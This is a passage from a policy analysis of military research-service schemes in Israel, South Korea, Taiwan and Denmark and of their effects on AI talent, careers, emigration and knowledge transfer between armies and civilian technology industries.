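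The study would be difficult to repeat at Talpiot, partly because the program is so small. Suppose a researcher compared the 20 weakest recruits admitted each year with the 20 strongest candidates rejected, over 40 years, giving 800 people in each group. If 3% of one group and 2% of the other founded a billion-dollar company, there would be 24 founders in one and 16 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More common outcomes would give a clearer answer. If 25% of those admitted and 20% of those rejected started any company, the counts would be 200 and 160, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

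The best candidates Talpiot rejects tend to join other elite units, so comparing them with those it admits would show only how much better Talpiot is than the next-best posting. A senior official also personally approves each recruit, which makes the cutoff between admission and rejection less clear.

South Korea's doctoral track is much better suited to the method because it is larger and ranks applicants by a published formula. A researcher could follow applicants who narrowly won or missed a place and count their papers, patents and later jobs in AI. The English test helps because it admits some applicants and excludes others for reasons that have little to do with scientific ability.

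Such a study would miss the students who may go to graduate school only because it lets them do research instead of serving as soldiers, because applicants on both sides of the cut-off have already made that choice. In an earlier South Korean survey, 32.3% of science and engineering students who had not yet served said they would go to graduate school if they could then serve as researchers at a small company. Not all of them would follow through, and some would have gone anyway, but even a fraction would add to the country's supply of researchers.

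### Skills, contacts and reputation

If a technical unit does help its veterans, the reason could be the skills they learn, the people they meet, or the unit's reputation with employers. The reason matters for policy because new skills add to what a country can do, whereas the unit's reputation may only help one applicant get a job ahead of another who is equally good.

Swed and Butler (2013), in *Military Capital in the Israeli Hi-Tech Industry*, similarly divide the advantage into skills, social ties and shared habits of work. They used a 2007 government survey of 4,000 technology and communications workers and a private firm's 2012 survey of 500. About 90% of technology workers were veterans, compared with about 60% of all Israelis, and Swed and Butler concluded that military service was the best explanation for who works in the industry.

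That comparison exaggerates the role of service. Arab citizens and ultra-Orthodox Jews made up about 30% of the population, and very few of them served in the army or worked in technology. If nearly all of the 60% who had served came from the other 70%, then about 86% of that group had served, only slightly below the industry's 90%. Lack of service may partly explain why the two groups find it hard to enter the industry, but schooling and discrimination also matter, and the surveys cannot separate these effects.

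The type of unit is more informative. About 60% of the workers had served in combat or technological units, which together account for about 20% of the army's personnel. Veterans of technological units were most common in start-ups, where their skills and close ties to former comrades would be most useful. Combat veterans were most common in large Israeli companies. Swed and Butler attribute this to a shared military culture, since combat veterans such as tank commanders have few technical skills to offer. However, both kinds of unit choose their recruits carefully, so selection could also explain the pattern.

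Some employers treat service in a particular military unit as a qualification. Israeli job advertisements often ask for a computer science degree or service in a technological unit. One manager hired his first employees from his old unit regardless of their expertise, because he thought they learned fast and were loyal. Another founder concluded that such hires became a liability once the company grew.

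The role of contacts is easiest to see in Unit 81. Shulman counted about 100 people who served there between 2003 and 2010 and had together founded 50 companies by early 2021. Former officers start a company and hire people they used to command, who later leave to found their own. For example, Assaf Rappaport hired Yevgeny Dibrov as the first employee of his security company Adallom. After Microsoft bought Adallom, Dibrov started Armis and Rappaport started Wiz, and each invested in the other's company. Because the unit's size is secret, outsiders cannot calculate what share of its members became founders.

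These ties presumably save time and reduce the risk of a bad hire. But an investor who backs only former comrades may pass over a better founder who served elsewhere. Counting the companies a well-connected group has founded therefore tends to overstate what the group adds to the economy.

Honig, Lerner and Raban (2006), in *Social Capital and the Linkages of High-Tech Companies*, looked for the effect of reputation more directly by comparing investment and financial results among 200 new Israeli technology companies with and without links to the defence system. Swed and Butler report from the same research that 85.4% of the entrepreneurs were veterans and that more than half of the start-ups had at least one former officer among the founders. Comparing companies this way does not show whether defence links helped them or whether abler founders had better links.

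Evidence from outside the elite units also suggests that contacts made during service raise later wages. Asali (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Future Earnings*, used Israeli census data to study men from the Druze minority, who are subject to the draft. Service raised their wages by 18% at ages 25 to 34 and by 23% at 35 to 44. Asali found that improved skills did not explain the gain, and thought the most likely reason was the people these men met during service.

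The growth with age also makes it less likely that employers were simply impressed by the service record. That record should help most at the start of a career, before an employer has seen the person's work, whereas contacts can keep bringing better jobs for decades. But Druze men may gain more from army contacts than most recruits do, because the army introduces them to members of the Jewish majority whom they might not otherwise meet. A programmer from Tel Aviv whose parents work in technology probably needs such introductions less.

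Grönqvist and Lindqvist reached a different view about Sweden. Their evidence pointed to leadership skills rather than networks or reputation, although they could not rule out other explanations. The explanation may well depend on the country and the job.

### What ordinary service costs able people

A research job also spares a man ordinary service, so its value depends partly on what he would have lost by serving. Denmark offers unusually good evidence because it chooses conscripts by lottery. Men whom the army finds fit draw a number from 1 to 36,000, and the defence ministry later announces a threshold. Men with numbers below it are drafted unless they have already volunteered. Because the draw is random, the men above and below the threshold are alike apart from the draft.

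Bingley, Lundborg and Lyk-Jensen (2020), in *The Opportunity Costs of Mandatory Military Service*, found that men with high ability lost about $23,000 in lifetime earnings by serving, while men with low ability lost nothing. Interrupted education was an important reason for the loss. Service had little effect on health or crime.

The $23,000 loss for high-ability Danish conscripts is only $575 a year over a 40-year career. But they served for just four to eight months, and the group was much broader than the small number of people who could do AI research. A South Korean doctoral student who spent 18 months in the army would lose more than twice as much time, while his field was moving quickly. His loss would probably be larger, although multiplying the Danish figure to match his length of service would only give a guess.

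Results elsewhere vary a great deal:

- In the United States, the Vietnam-era draft lowered conscripts' wages early in their careers, but the net effect was close to zero by the time they were 50. Card and Cardoso (2011), in *Can Compulsory Military Service Raise Civilian Wages?*, summarise this research and also cite losses in the Netherlands and gains in Sweden.
- In Spain, compulsory service reduced earnings by about 20%, according to *The impact of mandatory military service on labor outcomes* (2025), which also found effects that lasted beyond the years of service.

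The differences are unsurprising because countries drafted men at different ages and for different lengths of time. A man who leaves school at 16 has less to lose from an interruption than one halfway through a degree. The Danish result is the most relevant to AI because it separates men by ability.

In a preliminary draft, *The Role of Military Service in Human Capital Formation*, Bingley, Lyk-Jensen and Rosdahl (2019) also tested whether conscripts gain skills. They linked Danish draft lottery numbers to an international test of adult skills that about 1,000 of the men had taken. Men with a low lottery number scored 0.147 standard deviations higher in literacy and were 32.2 percentage points more likely to have served. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effect of service of about 0.46 standard deviations, which would move an average man to roughly the 68th percentile about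 ten years after he served. The effects on numeracy and on solving problems with computers were smaller, at 0.28 and 0.23 standard deviations, and men of above-average ability seemed to gain most.

If these results are right, service can improve able men's skills and still cost them money, because they lose time and education. But the margins of error in the draft look too small for a sample of this size. The skills test provides ten possible scores for each person, and the calculation may have counted them as ten different people. In that case, the true margins are about three times as wide. The gain in literacy would still be statistically significant, but the other gains and the extra benefit for able men would be doubtful.

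Together, the Danish studies suggest that much of the benefit of research service to an AI specialist is that it protects his career from interruption. A country without a draft would not need to offer this protection. South Korea could provide it by exempting him, which would also let him choose his employer freely. The case for the scheme therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as extra research, help for companies that cannot recruit, or fairness to the men who do serve.

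Researchers will soon be able to measure this in Taiwan, because men born a few weeks apart around the end of 2004 owe different lengths of service and only the older ones can do research service. Daelen (2025), in *Did You Serve?*, makes a similar comparison of German men born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, which affected whether they served before Germany suspended its draft in 2011. The comparison in Taiwan could show how the whole change affects graduates' careers, but it could not separate the effect of the longer term from that of losing research service. Policymakers would also learn more from it than from the totals of patents and papers that Taiwan publishes now.

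### Small companies in South Korea

In *중소기업 전문연구요원제도의 효과성 분석과 정책과제* (2020), a report from a state-backed institute for small business, Noh Min-seon tried to measure what research conscripts contribute to the small and medium-sized companies that employ them. The report shows how much these companies depend on conscripts. At the end of 2019, they had 4,302 male researchers aged 29 or younger with a master's or a doctorate, and 2,237 of them (52%) were doing research in place of military service. With women included, the share was 33%.

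Small companies find it hard to compete for such people. Kim's *SME Research and Development Shows High Dependence on Military Service Special Cases* reports that large corporations' share of South Korean business research spending rose from 72.0% in 2008 to 77.6% in 2018. Without the scheme, many of the 2,237 would probably have been soldiers or worked for bigger companies. The scheme clearly changes where young researchers work, but it does not necessarily raise the number of researchers in the country.

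Noh surveyed 562 small companies in early 2020 and matched those that used research conscripts with similar ones that did not. Annual sales were 1.77 billion won higher at the companies that used conscripts, with a standard error of 945 million won and a 95% confidence interval from about 80 million won lower to about 3.6 billion won higher. If the conscripts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold.

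Matching also accounts only for the features a researcher has recorded. A company with a promising new product may hire conscripts because it expects to grow, and its sales would have risen without them. The report also found that each additional research conscript was associated with an increase of 10.7 to 12.6 percentage points in sales growth. This problem seems to affect that result too, since one new graduate probably doesn't usually have that much effect.

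Noh then used the sales estimate to calculate a benefit to the whole economy in 2019 of 1.76 trillion won in added value, or 0.092% of GDP, and 15,011 jobs. Small companies had 2,580 research conscripts, so that would be nearly six jobs per conscript. These totals are much less certain than they look because they all depend on the original figure of 1.77 billion won, which has a wide margin of error.

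The evidence on what happens after service is simpler. Noh asked 111 companies about the last research conscript to finish his term:

| When he left | Share |
|---|---|
| Before his term ended | 9.9% |
| On the day it ended | 40.5% |
| Within a month afterwards | 16.2% |
| Stayed longer than a month | 33.3% |

Noh concluded that many of these men saw the end of their term much as soldiers see discharge. By contrast, Taiwan reported in 2018 that 65.1% of its research conscripts stayed for at least three months. When a researcher leaves a South Korean company, it loses someone it has trained for up to three years, but his next employer gets an experienced researcher. The country therefore loses nothing if he stays in the field and does not emigrate.

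The scheme also does little for poorer regions. Only 11.5% of research conscripts at small companies worked outside the Seoul area, compared with 31.3% of other researchers at such companies. Of the 2,580 conscripts, 1,031 (40%) worked in software or industrial design. Small software companies may therefore have gained more research labour from the general scheme than large companies will gain from South Korea's new AI pilot, which was designed for them.

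### AI places and the AI workforce

Even with every place filled, South Korea's AI pilot would have only 720 people, about 9% of the 8,364 doing research service of every kind in 2019. Their share of the national AI workforce is unclear because it depends on who counts as an AI worker. For illustration, the pilot's yearly intake of 240 would add 1.2% to a workforce of 20,000 specialists and about 0.5% to one of 50,000. If half of them would have taken similar jobs anyway, the real additions would be half as large.

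The figures for the other countries are even less exact:

| Country | Nearest yearly figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 240 | Places labelled as AI, many of them at appliance laboratories |
| Taiwan | About 470 | Conscripts in software posts, if software's share of those hired matches its 18% share of requested posts |
| Israel | About 38 | Talpiot graduates in all fields; several hundred more join Unit 81 and similar units |
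| Singapore | Fewer than 106 | Average enrolment in ten work-learn schemes, most of them outside AI |

None of these schemes is large enough to supply a national AI industry by itself. A small group can matter if its members are exceptional, as Talpiot's share of Israel's billion-dollar companies suggests. A country that wants leading researchers should therefore care more about whom it selects than about adding places. If it needs thousands of people to apply existing AI tools, it would do better to expand ordinary university courses.

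### Coding at 19 when AI writes the code

Technical units became famous when few 19-year-olds had written serious software. AI systems now write much of the code at technology companies, and a teenager using them at home can build in a weekend what might once have taken a team of conscripts several weeks. This could make early practice in a military unit less valuable.

Yaniv Golan, an Israeli venture investor, argues the opposite in *IDF tech units are still essential to Israel's high-tech future*. He writes that, for security reasons, soldiers in Unit 8200 may not use outside AI tools to write code. They have to write programs from scratch, improve them by hand and submit them to strict review. He believes this teaches them why each part of a system works, so that when they later use AI in a civilian job, they can spot logical flaws and recognise when generic code does not suit the problem.

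Someone who has never had to find a fault in a program will struggle to judge whether an AI system has fixed one. The skill matters most where errors have serious consequences, as in security software or drone control. People who can work without AI may also become rarer, which would make them more valuable to employers.

But Golan offers no data, and his firm invests in the kind of start-up that these veterans create. Service can also leave gaps in soldiers' skills. A conscript who spends 32 months without the AI tools that civilian programmers use every day misses the chance to learn how to divide work with them, check their results and run several at once. He could presumably catch up on the tools in a few months, but it would be harder to make up for 32 months spent mostly on routine programming that companies no longer pay people to do.

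The ban may not last. It covers outside tools, but an army can run AI models on its own closed networks. If Unit 8200 does so widely, its soldiers will work much more like civilian programmers, and the advantage Golan describes will shrink.

Other parts of the training should keep their value better. Unit 81 trains people to solve real problems with complete systems, and it also takes people who are not programmers. Rappaport had studied mathematics and physics and had no interest in computers before he enlisted. When AI writes the code, people still need to choose the right problem, test the system and lead the team. The Swedish study suggests that leadership training in particular can affect a career for decades.

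AI's effect on programming favours some routes over others. A degree in mathematics or physics followed by research, as in Talpiot, depends little on any particular way of programming. A short course that trains school-leavers as junior programmers is more vulnerable, because AI now does much of that work. Conscripts at a civilian company or laboratory can normally use the same tools as their colleagues and are not isolated on a closed military network.

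An experiment could test Golan's claim fairly cheaply. Researchers could give the same AI tools to veterans of technical units and civilian programmers with similar school results, then ask them to find hidden faults in a large program. If the veterans found more, their training would probably be worth keeping as it is. If they did no better, the army would have good reason to spend less training time on writing code by hand.

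## Effects on emigration and return

South Korea's plan to expand research service would spare scientists an interruption to their work, and Bizhankook also interprets it as an attempt to stop talented people from moving abroad. Science universities made a similar argument when they fought to save the scheme in 2016. To reduce emigration, the scheme has to persuade men to stay who would otherwise have left. Delaying their departure by three years would achieve little.

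### How many AI specialists leave

South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, has made the most detailed count. Its researchers identified people with AI skills from the LinkedIn profiles of about 1.1 million people who had worked in the country between 2010 and 2024. Asia Business Daily's *They Might All Be Lost Abroad* reports that in 2024 there were about 57,000 AI professionals and 11,000 working overseas, or 16% of the total. That percentage is correct only if the 57,000 are the people still in the country. The share abroad was about six percentage points higher than among other workers. Of the AI professionals who changed jobs that year, 1.4% moved abroad.

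More AI workers left South Korea than arrived in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). Research service was available throughout this period and did not stop the outflow. The outflow was already under way when large companies were excluded from research service in 2013, so the exclusion cannot have started it, though it may have made it worse. The Bank of Korea's method relies on LinkedIn profiles and probably overstates the share of workers abroad, because people who work for foreign companies have more reason to keep a profile.

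The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has newer figures from two sources. For each country, LinkedIn subtracts departures of AI talent from arrivals and divides the result by its number of members there. The data company Zeki tracks a narrower group, people who have produced AI research, datasets or models. Zeki reports flows as 12-month averages, which the table multiplies by 12 to give yearly totals.

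| 2025 | South Korea | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn: net flow per 10,000 members | −0.35 | −1.01 |
| LinkedIn: AI talent per 10,000 members | 105 | 210 |
| Net loss as a share of AI talent | 0.33% | 0.48% |
| Zeki: net flow of authors and inventors | −21 | −23 |
| Zeki: authors and inventors in the country | 5,960 | 5,190 |
| Net loss as a share of authors and inventors | 0.35% | 0.44% |

Both sources suggest that each country loses one AI specialist in every 200 to 300 a year. The LinkedIn figures are rough because the Index prints two different values for some countries. South Korea's figure barely changed, from −0.30 in 2023 to −0.36 in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness*. A small net loss can still hurt a country if the people who leave are much more skilled than those who arrive, but neither source measures that difference.

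Neither LinkedIn nor Zeki covers Taiwan, so its balance of AI talent remains unclear. Singapore, which has no research service, gains AI talent in LinkedIn's data but loses about 31 authors and inventors a year in Zeki's. These totals reveal little about conscription, since many of the arrivals are presumably foreigners who never have to serve.

### Why South Korean scientists think of leaving

In November 2025 the Bank of Korea published a survey of more than 2,700 scientists and engineers at home and abroad. Of those in South Korea, 42.9% were considering moving overseas for work within three years. The share was 70% among those in their twenties and thirties, according to Asia Business Daily's *They Offer Twice the Salary, How Can They Refuse?*. Only 5.9% of respondents in the country had concrete plans, which is probably a better guide to how many will go. The survey covered science and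 engineering as a whole, and the published results give no separate figures for men who did research service.

Pay was the main reason respondents gave. Overseas salaries were about twice as high on average, although the gap varied with experience. Respondents also named the research environment and professional networks (61.1%) and secure career opportunities (48.8%). The incentive to leave is probably stronger in AI, because South Korean employers pay AI specialists only 6% more than other workers, compared with 25% in the United States and about 15% in Britain and France.

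Yoon (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea*, reports on a state institute's study of 70,167 people who earned doctorates between 2018 and 2025. In 2025, 17.7% of those in natural sciences and 11.5% of those in engineering planned to go abroad, the highest shares in the period. Most of those planning to leave wanted a postdoctoral post. Song Seung-won, a researcher at the institute, considers this a normal stage in a research career and thinks the government should concentrate on bringing people back afterwards. But the share who wanted ordinary employment abroad also rose, from 6.1% in 2018 to 12% in 2025.

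Research service does little to address any of these reasons. It does not raise a man's pay above the domestic level or give him better colleagues. The AI pilot may give some men a better research environment by letting them work in large companies' laboratories. Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, has said that besides pay, scientists care about whom they work with and whether they can keep developing. In The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'national scientists' program to curb AI talent exodus*, he lists reform of military service as only one of several measures under consideration.

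### What research service is worth over 36 months

A simple calculation shows which men the scheme is likely to hold. Suppose research service pays 4 million won a month, the army pays 1.5 million, and an ordinary AI job in South Korea pays 6 million. These are assumptions, not current pay scales. Over 36 months, in millions of won:

research service = 36 × 4 = 144

army, then a job = 18 × 1.5 + 18 × 6 = 135

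The researcher earns 9 million won more. If the second man leaves the army for a foreign job that pays 20 million won a month, he earns 27 + 360 = 387 million won, far more than the researcher. The two routes pay the same when the later monthly wage is 2 × 4 − 1.5 = 6.5 million won, only slightly above the ordinary domestic wage. On pay alone, the scheme therefore gives people with ordinary offers more reason to stay than people with the best offers, whom a government most wants to keep.

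The Bank of Korea's survey offers one way to set a more realistic foreign wage. If the foreign job pays twice the assumed domestic wage, or 12 million won a month, the army route yields a total of 243 million won. Research service yields 216 million, even if it pays the full 6 million a month. The gap is much wider at the top of the market. According to the website AI Matters, leading American technology companies often pay new master's and doctoral graduates more than $400,000 a year. At about 1,400 won to the dollar, $400,000 a year is roughly 47 million won a month before American taxes and rents.

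The calculation so far leaves out the value of unbroken research, the scheme's main attraction. Suppose staying in the laboratory adds V million won to later earnings. The break-even wage then rises to 6.5 + V/18. The Danish lottery study estimated the lifetime loss to able conscripts at about $23,000, or roughly 30 million won, for a much shorter term of service, so V = 100 is a generous assumption for South Korea. The table gives the researcher's advantage over the man who joins the army first.

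| Monthly wage after the army | V = 0 | V = 30 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (ordinary job at home) | +9 | +39 | +109 |
| 12 (average foreign offer) | −99 | −69 | +1 |
| 20 (very good foreign offer) | −243 | −213 | −143 |

Uninterrupted research makes the scheme much more attractive to a man with an average foreign offer. If it is worth 100 million won to him, the scheme becomes slightly better than army service. A man with a very good offer is still better off serving in the army first. However, three more years of publications can also raise the foreign offers a researcher receives, so the uninterrupted research that attracts him to the scheme may later help him leave the country.

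People do not choose a country on pay alone. A man may take the research job at a financial loss because he dreads military service or wants to stay near his family. The scheme may also have an earlier effect, which the example leaves out, by persuading students to do their doctorates at home instead of abroad.

### When the three years end

A man who completes research service is free to emigrate the next day. In Noh Min-seon's survey of small companies, two in five of the most recent research conscripts left their company on the day their term ended, but the survey did not establish where they went. Neither the Bank of Korea's published results nor the study of new doctoral graduates separates these men from other scientists, so it is unclear how many of them go abroad. In Taiwan, nearly 70% stay with their employer at least for a time, so a mass departure at discharge is unlikely.

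The scheme's timing suggests that it delays doctoral students' emigration. Because men must spend the final year at another institution, a man who wants a postdoctoral post in the United States can usually start it only a year later than a woman who graduated with him. He could change his mind during that year if he marries or finds that he likes industrial research, but he might equally spend it applying to foreign laboratories.

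As in Taiwan, women would make a useful comparison group. Zeki's data include roughly 1,100 women among South Korea's AI authors and inventors. Researchers could follow men and women with the same degrees for ten years, using job histories like those the Bank of Korea collected. If research service only postponed departures, the men would leave less often at first and then catch up. A lasting gap would suggest that the scheme keeps people in South Korea, provided the men and women were otherwise similarly inclined to leave.

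### Coming home before the age limit

Conscription can also discourage people who have left from returning. A Taiwanese man who finishes a doctorate in California at 30, when his deferment ends, and takes a job there would have to serve if he returned straight away, but not if he waited until 37, when he would be past the age limit. He would presumably risk punishment for staying away without a deferment, but by then he may have a family and a senior post abroad, and no wish to return.

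In 2009, Taiwanese officials could use research service to attract men living abroad back home, but they cannot do so with men born in 2005 or later. In South Korea, a man who returns at 34 cannot complete the doctoral track before its age limit. Whether the army would then draft him depends on the country's rules for men living abroad.

Even a returning man who qualifies for research service may prefer the army if he intends to go abroad again afterwards, because he would lose much less income. If he earns 20 million won a month abroad, 18 months in the army at the assumed pay costs him 18 × 18.5 = 333 million won. Three years of research service costs him 36 × 16 = 576 million won.

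Singapore's strict punishment of defaulters probably leads many men to serve on time, but it gives those who have already defaulted a strong reason never to return.

### Paying people to return

South Korea also plans to pay for top AI researchers to return. The Generative AI Frontier Talent programme will run from 2027 to 2030 and aims to bring home 20 people, with up to 1.5 billion won a year for each person's salary and research costs. Money Today's *15 billion won per person, come back to Korea* gives the details, although the 15 billion in its English headline is a translation error. The first year's budget of 25 billion won covers all 20 people at the maximum rate for ten months. The science ministry will put the money into the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which will invest it in companies building South Korean AI models, and those companies will hire the researchers.

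A research place costs the state far less than bringing back a researcher from abroad. The employer pays the salary, and the state's cost is the 18 months of a soldier's time that the army loses. At the assumed market wage of 6 million won a month, that time is worth 108 million won. The yearly budget for one returning researcher therefore equals the cost of about 14 research places.

The price of a place is not the price of keeping someone, however, because most of the men in these places might have stayed anyway:

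cost per person kept = cost per place ÷ share who stay because of the scheme

If one man in 14 stays only because of the scheme, keeping him costs about 1.5 billion won, the same as a year of support for a returning researcher. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry has estimated that the country loses more than 500 million won in taxes and education costs for each professional who leaves, according to Asia Business Daily's *The More Capable, the More They Leave*. By that measure, retention alone would cover the scheme's cost if slightly more than one man in five stayed because of it. No published figure shows whether the real share is that high, and the scheme may have other benefits that justify its cost.

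The return programme spends its money on people who have already left, though some may have planned to come home anyway. It also recruits proven researchers, whereas a conscript with a new master's degree may not become one. Each returnee costs three times the chamber's estimate every year, and would need to be worth much more to the country than an average professional to justify that. Even 1.5 billion won may not be enough to attract them. Money Today reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi offered Luo Fuli, one of the researchers behind a DeepSeek model, about 2 billion won a year in salary alone.

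For researchers already in South Korea, the government plans to name 20 "national scientists" a year for five years. Each will receive 100 million won a year for research, one-fifteenth of the maximum a returning researcher can receive.

### Israeli technology workers since 2023

In Israel, reserve duty is the part of military service most likely to drive engineers abroad, because it falls on people who already have careers and foreign contacts. The number of Israelis leaving has risen sharply since 2022, although much of the rise came before the war. *Spike in number of Israelis leaving country may be harmful to security* (Lazaroff, 2026) reports figures for the whole population from a Tel Aviv University study, and the Israel Innovation Authority's *More than 400,000 Employees in Israeli High-Tech in 2025* reports figures for technology workers.

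| Departures | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Israelis, for at least 3 months | 66,966 | 86,509 | 91,499 | 90,922 |
| All Israelis, for at least 12 months | 35,698 | 49,925 | 49,677 | Due in 2027 |
| Technology workers leaving long-term, average per month in July and August | 610 | 867 | 944 | Lower than 2024 (estimate) |

The Israel Innovation Authority counts technology workers as having left long-term if they are away for at least nine months of a year, the first three of them consecutive. It identifies these workers from the 2022 census, so its count misses anyone who joined the industry later. The count also does not subtract people who return. The authority's earlier *2025 High-Tech Employment Status Report* (2025) put the total from October 2023 to July 2024 at about 8,300, or 2.1% of the industry's workforce.

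Summer departures of technology workers rose by 334 a month between 2022 and 2024, and 257 of that increase occurred by the summer of 2023. The Hamas attack and the mass call-up of reservists came that October, so they cannot explain the earlier rise. The authority points to the government's plan to overhaul the courts, announced that year. Technology workers' summer departures rose by 42% in 2023, similar to the 40% rise in long departures across the Israeli population over the year.

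The war then brought a short surge in departures. In October 2023, 1,207 technology workers left long-term, nearly three times as many as in October 2022, but by October 2024 the figure had fallen back to 434. People who left within weeks of the attack were probably reacting to the danger, since few could yet have served for long.

The effect of long reserve duty should appear later, as days of service add up. The third of reservists who served more than 150 days spent about five months or more away from a job or a young company. *Israeli high-tech faces mounting brain drain amid AI disruption and war strain* (i24NEWS, 2026) lists the strain of reserve duty among the causes of departures, along with cautious investors, a strong shekel and the cost of living, but does not estimate how much each contributes. The emigrants interviewed in *The Israelis who left* (Fox, 2026) spoke of security,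 living costs and lost faith in the country's future. The Innovation Authority's analysis does not mention reserve duty.

The authority estimates that departures fell in 2025, though they should have kept rising if call-ups were the main cause. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because some reservists may feel unable to leave their comrades during a war and go once it ends. In a survey of employers, 35% of technology companies reported more requests to relocate in the second half of 2025, and 19% reported that more employees had moved.

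The state already holds much of the data needed to estimate how reserve duty affects emigration. The army records how many days each reservist served, and the border authority records who left the country. Comparing emigration rates between engineers of the same age and family situation who served 20 days and those who served 200 would give a reasonable first estimate.

The answer would also matter for the length of conscription, because the army expects a shorter compulsory term to require more reserve days. An 18-year-old conscript can seldom move abroad to avoid a longer term, but a 32-year-old machine-learning engineer with an American employer can leave to avoid extra reserve duty.

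## How knowledge moves between the armed forces and civilian AI

An engineer who leaves the Israeli army and stays in the country can apply much of what he learned as a soldier to a civilian job. When the army recalls him for reserve duty, he brings what he has since learned at work. Armies and companies also exchange knowledge through joint projects and by sharing data and computers.

| Channel | What moves | What secrecy and ownership rules block |
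|---|---|---|
| People leaving service | Methods, habits of work, a sense of which problems matter | Classified code, data and details of past projects |
| Alumni networks and investors | Contacts, money, opinions of people | Very little among members; outsiders have no access |
| Reservists | Civilian methods, teaching material | Their employers' code and trade secrets |
| Shared projects | Software, trained models, trained staff | Data that may not leave a secure site |
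| Shared data and computing | Storage, processing power, records | Uses that security rules or a supplier's terms forbid |

### What people take with them

The most detailed research on these channels concerns Israeli software in the 1990s. *The Military as a Public Space* (Breznitz, 2002) draws on more than 80 interviews about Mamram, the army's main computing unit, and its school for programmers. The army claimed no patents or property rights in technology developed under its sponsorship, so programmers could reuse their methods and unclassified work when they left.

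Breznitz's best example is the way the army school designs courses. It starts from the job a student will do, devises a final exercise that imitates it, and then works out which lessons the student needs. For many years, trainee programmers finished their course by working in a team for a few days to write an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a programming language. Former officers took this approach to the private computing schools they founded. In December 1999 one of these schools, John Bryce Training, was running 26 year-long courses in system analysis with 20 to 25 students each. Those courses had 520 to 650 students in total, about twice as many as the army trained as programmers in a year.

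An intelligence unit can easily release a course plan, because an enemy learns nothing from it, but it cannot easily release its software, so its veterans mostly have to rely on what they remember and can do. Pavel Gurvich had been involved in data protection at school and trained in offensive cyber techniques before he enlisted, so the army built on an existing interest. He served in Unit 81 from 2001 to 2013 and founded the security company Guardicore with another veteran, Ariel Zeitlin, immediately after his discharge. By January 2021 the company was worth about $700 million, according to Shulman. Years of learning how attackers break into networks give a person a good idea of what a company needs to defend. Because Gurvich's military work is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Guardicore's product also used any specific design from it.

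Sometimes a veteran's product has little obvious connection to his military service. Adam Singolda worked on encryption in the army for seven years and then founded Taboola, whose software recommends things to read online. The Christian Science Monitor, which gave this example in 2014, also noted that an intelligence background is not always public. Any count of companies founded by intelligence veterans will therefore miss some, and a count of all veteran-founded companies will include many that took no technology from the army.

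### Alumni networks and investors

Guardicore raised money before it had a product. Its backers included Ariel Maislos, a veteran of Unit 81, and Ehud Barak, whom the founders knew from his time as defence minister. Zohar Zisapel, an older veteran who co-owned a data communications company, was the first investor in several of the unit's companies and chaired the boards of some. Tal Slobodkin, a former commander in the unit's cyber division, chaired the alumni association and managed StageOne, a venture capital fund that often invested in members' companies.

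A network like this provides technical help as well as money. A former official of the army's computing school told Breznitz that he would accept any consulting job because he was "at most four phone calls away from a world expert" on any software problem. Such access could be worth more to a small company than another employee. Military secrecy hardly interferes, since the caller needs advice on a civilian problem from someone he already trusts.

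The same arrangement disadvantages people outside the network. Breznitz pointed out that the school excluded Arab citizens and shared its materials only with reservists and hired consultants. He thought the country would gain if the school released its materials more regularly, but feared that formal rules might damage the trust that made people share.

In the survey that Swed and Butler used, the share of non-veterans was only about four percentage points higher at international companies' Israeli research centres than at Israeli companies. The managers of these centres may be veterans themselves, and technology graduates without a service record are uncommon in Israel, which could explain why the gap is small.

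### Why cybersecurity benefits more than AI research

Shulman's list of companies founded by Unit 81 veterans gives valuations for 41 of them. By her descriptions, 12 work in computer or cloud security and six in AI. The security companies were together worth about $3.95 billion, about five times the AI companies' total of about $0.8 billion. The valuations predate the generative AI boom, and some of the other companies also use machine learning, such as one that applies machine vision to building sites.

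Cybersecurity skills probably transfer from military to civilian work mainly because armies and companies use many of the same operating systems and networks. A soldier who has learned to break into these systems can help protect a bank without taking any code from the army. Some veterans' companies now use these skills to test AI models.

The army also started early. Slobodkin says it recognised a shortage of cyber specialists in the 1990s, changed how it selected recruits and wrote a special curriculum. Its veterans therefore entered a young industry with training that few civilians had. Universities and companies made most of the important advances in general AI research and published many of them, so a conscript has much less of an advantage in that field.

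AI research is also harder to carry in one's head. A large model depends on its training data and the numerical weights it learns, and a soldier has to leave both on the army's closed network. He keeps his experience of training models, but he needs expensive computers and new data to use it. He may also have no publications to show a university.

Breznitz also found that graduates of the programming school had less advanced mathematics and less depth in particular subjects than university graduates. Members of the academic reserve avoid this problem because they take a degree before they serve. In *The academic reserve*, Baram and Ben-Israel argue that scholars have concentrated on skills learned during service and overlooked the reserve's role in Israel's technology industry. Their argument seems particularly relevant to AI, because graduates can use what they learned at university without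 a censor's permission.

### Reservists bring civilian skills back

At the time of Breznitz's interviews, the army's computing school had about 100 full-time staff and 400 reservists, many of them experts from companies and universities. He estimates that the reservists worked 20,000 days a year in total, as many as the full-time staff. That comes to 50 days each, more than the 30 to 40 he gives as the usual limit, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. The reservists taught at least 97% of the classes in the most advanced courses.

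On duty, these reservists shared knowledge that they guarded in civilian life. One software engineer said he kept quiet in meetings at a private school because his material was too valuable to give away, but on reserve duty he wrote lessons and lectured to colleagues from other companies. The army's teaching material usually took at least a year to reach the civilian market, but reservists got it sooner. When one reservist could not write a set of classes for his civilian employer, an officer gave him a 120-page booklet by the army's best instructors.

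Reserve duty helped knowledge move between competing companies as well as between companies and the army. However, many of Breznitz's interviewees had run the school or built businesses on its methods, and he did not measure how much the exchange added to the industry's output. Engineers can now find much more teaching material online than in 2000, so a military school is probably less important for spreading ordinary programming knowledge.

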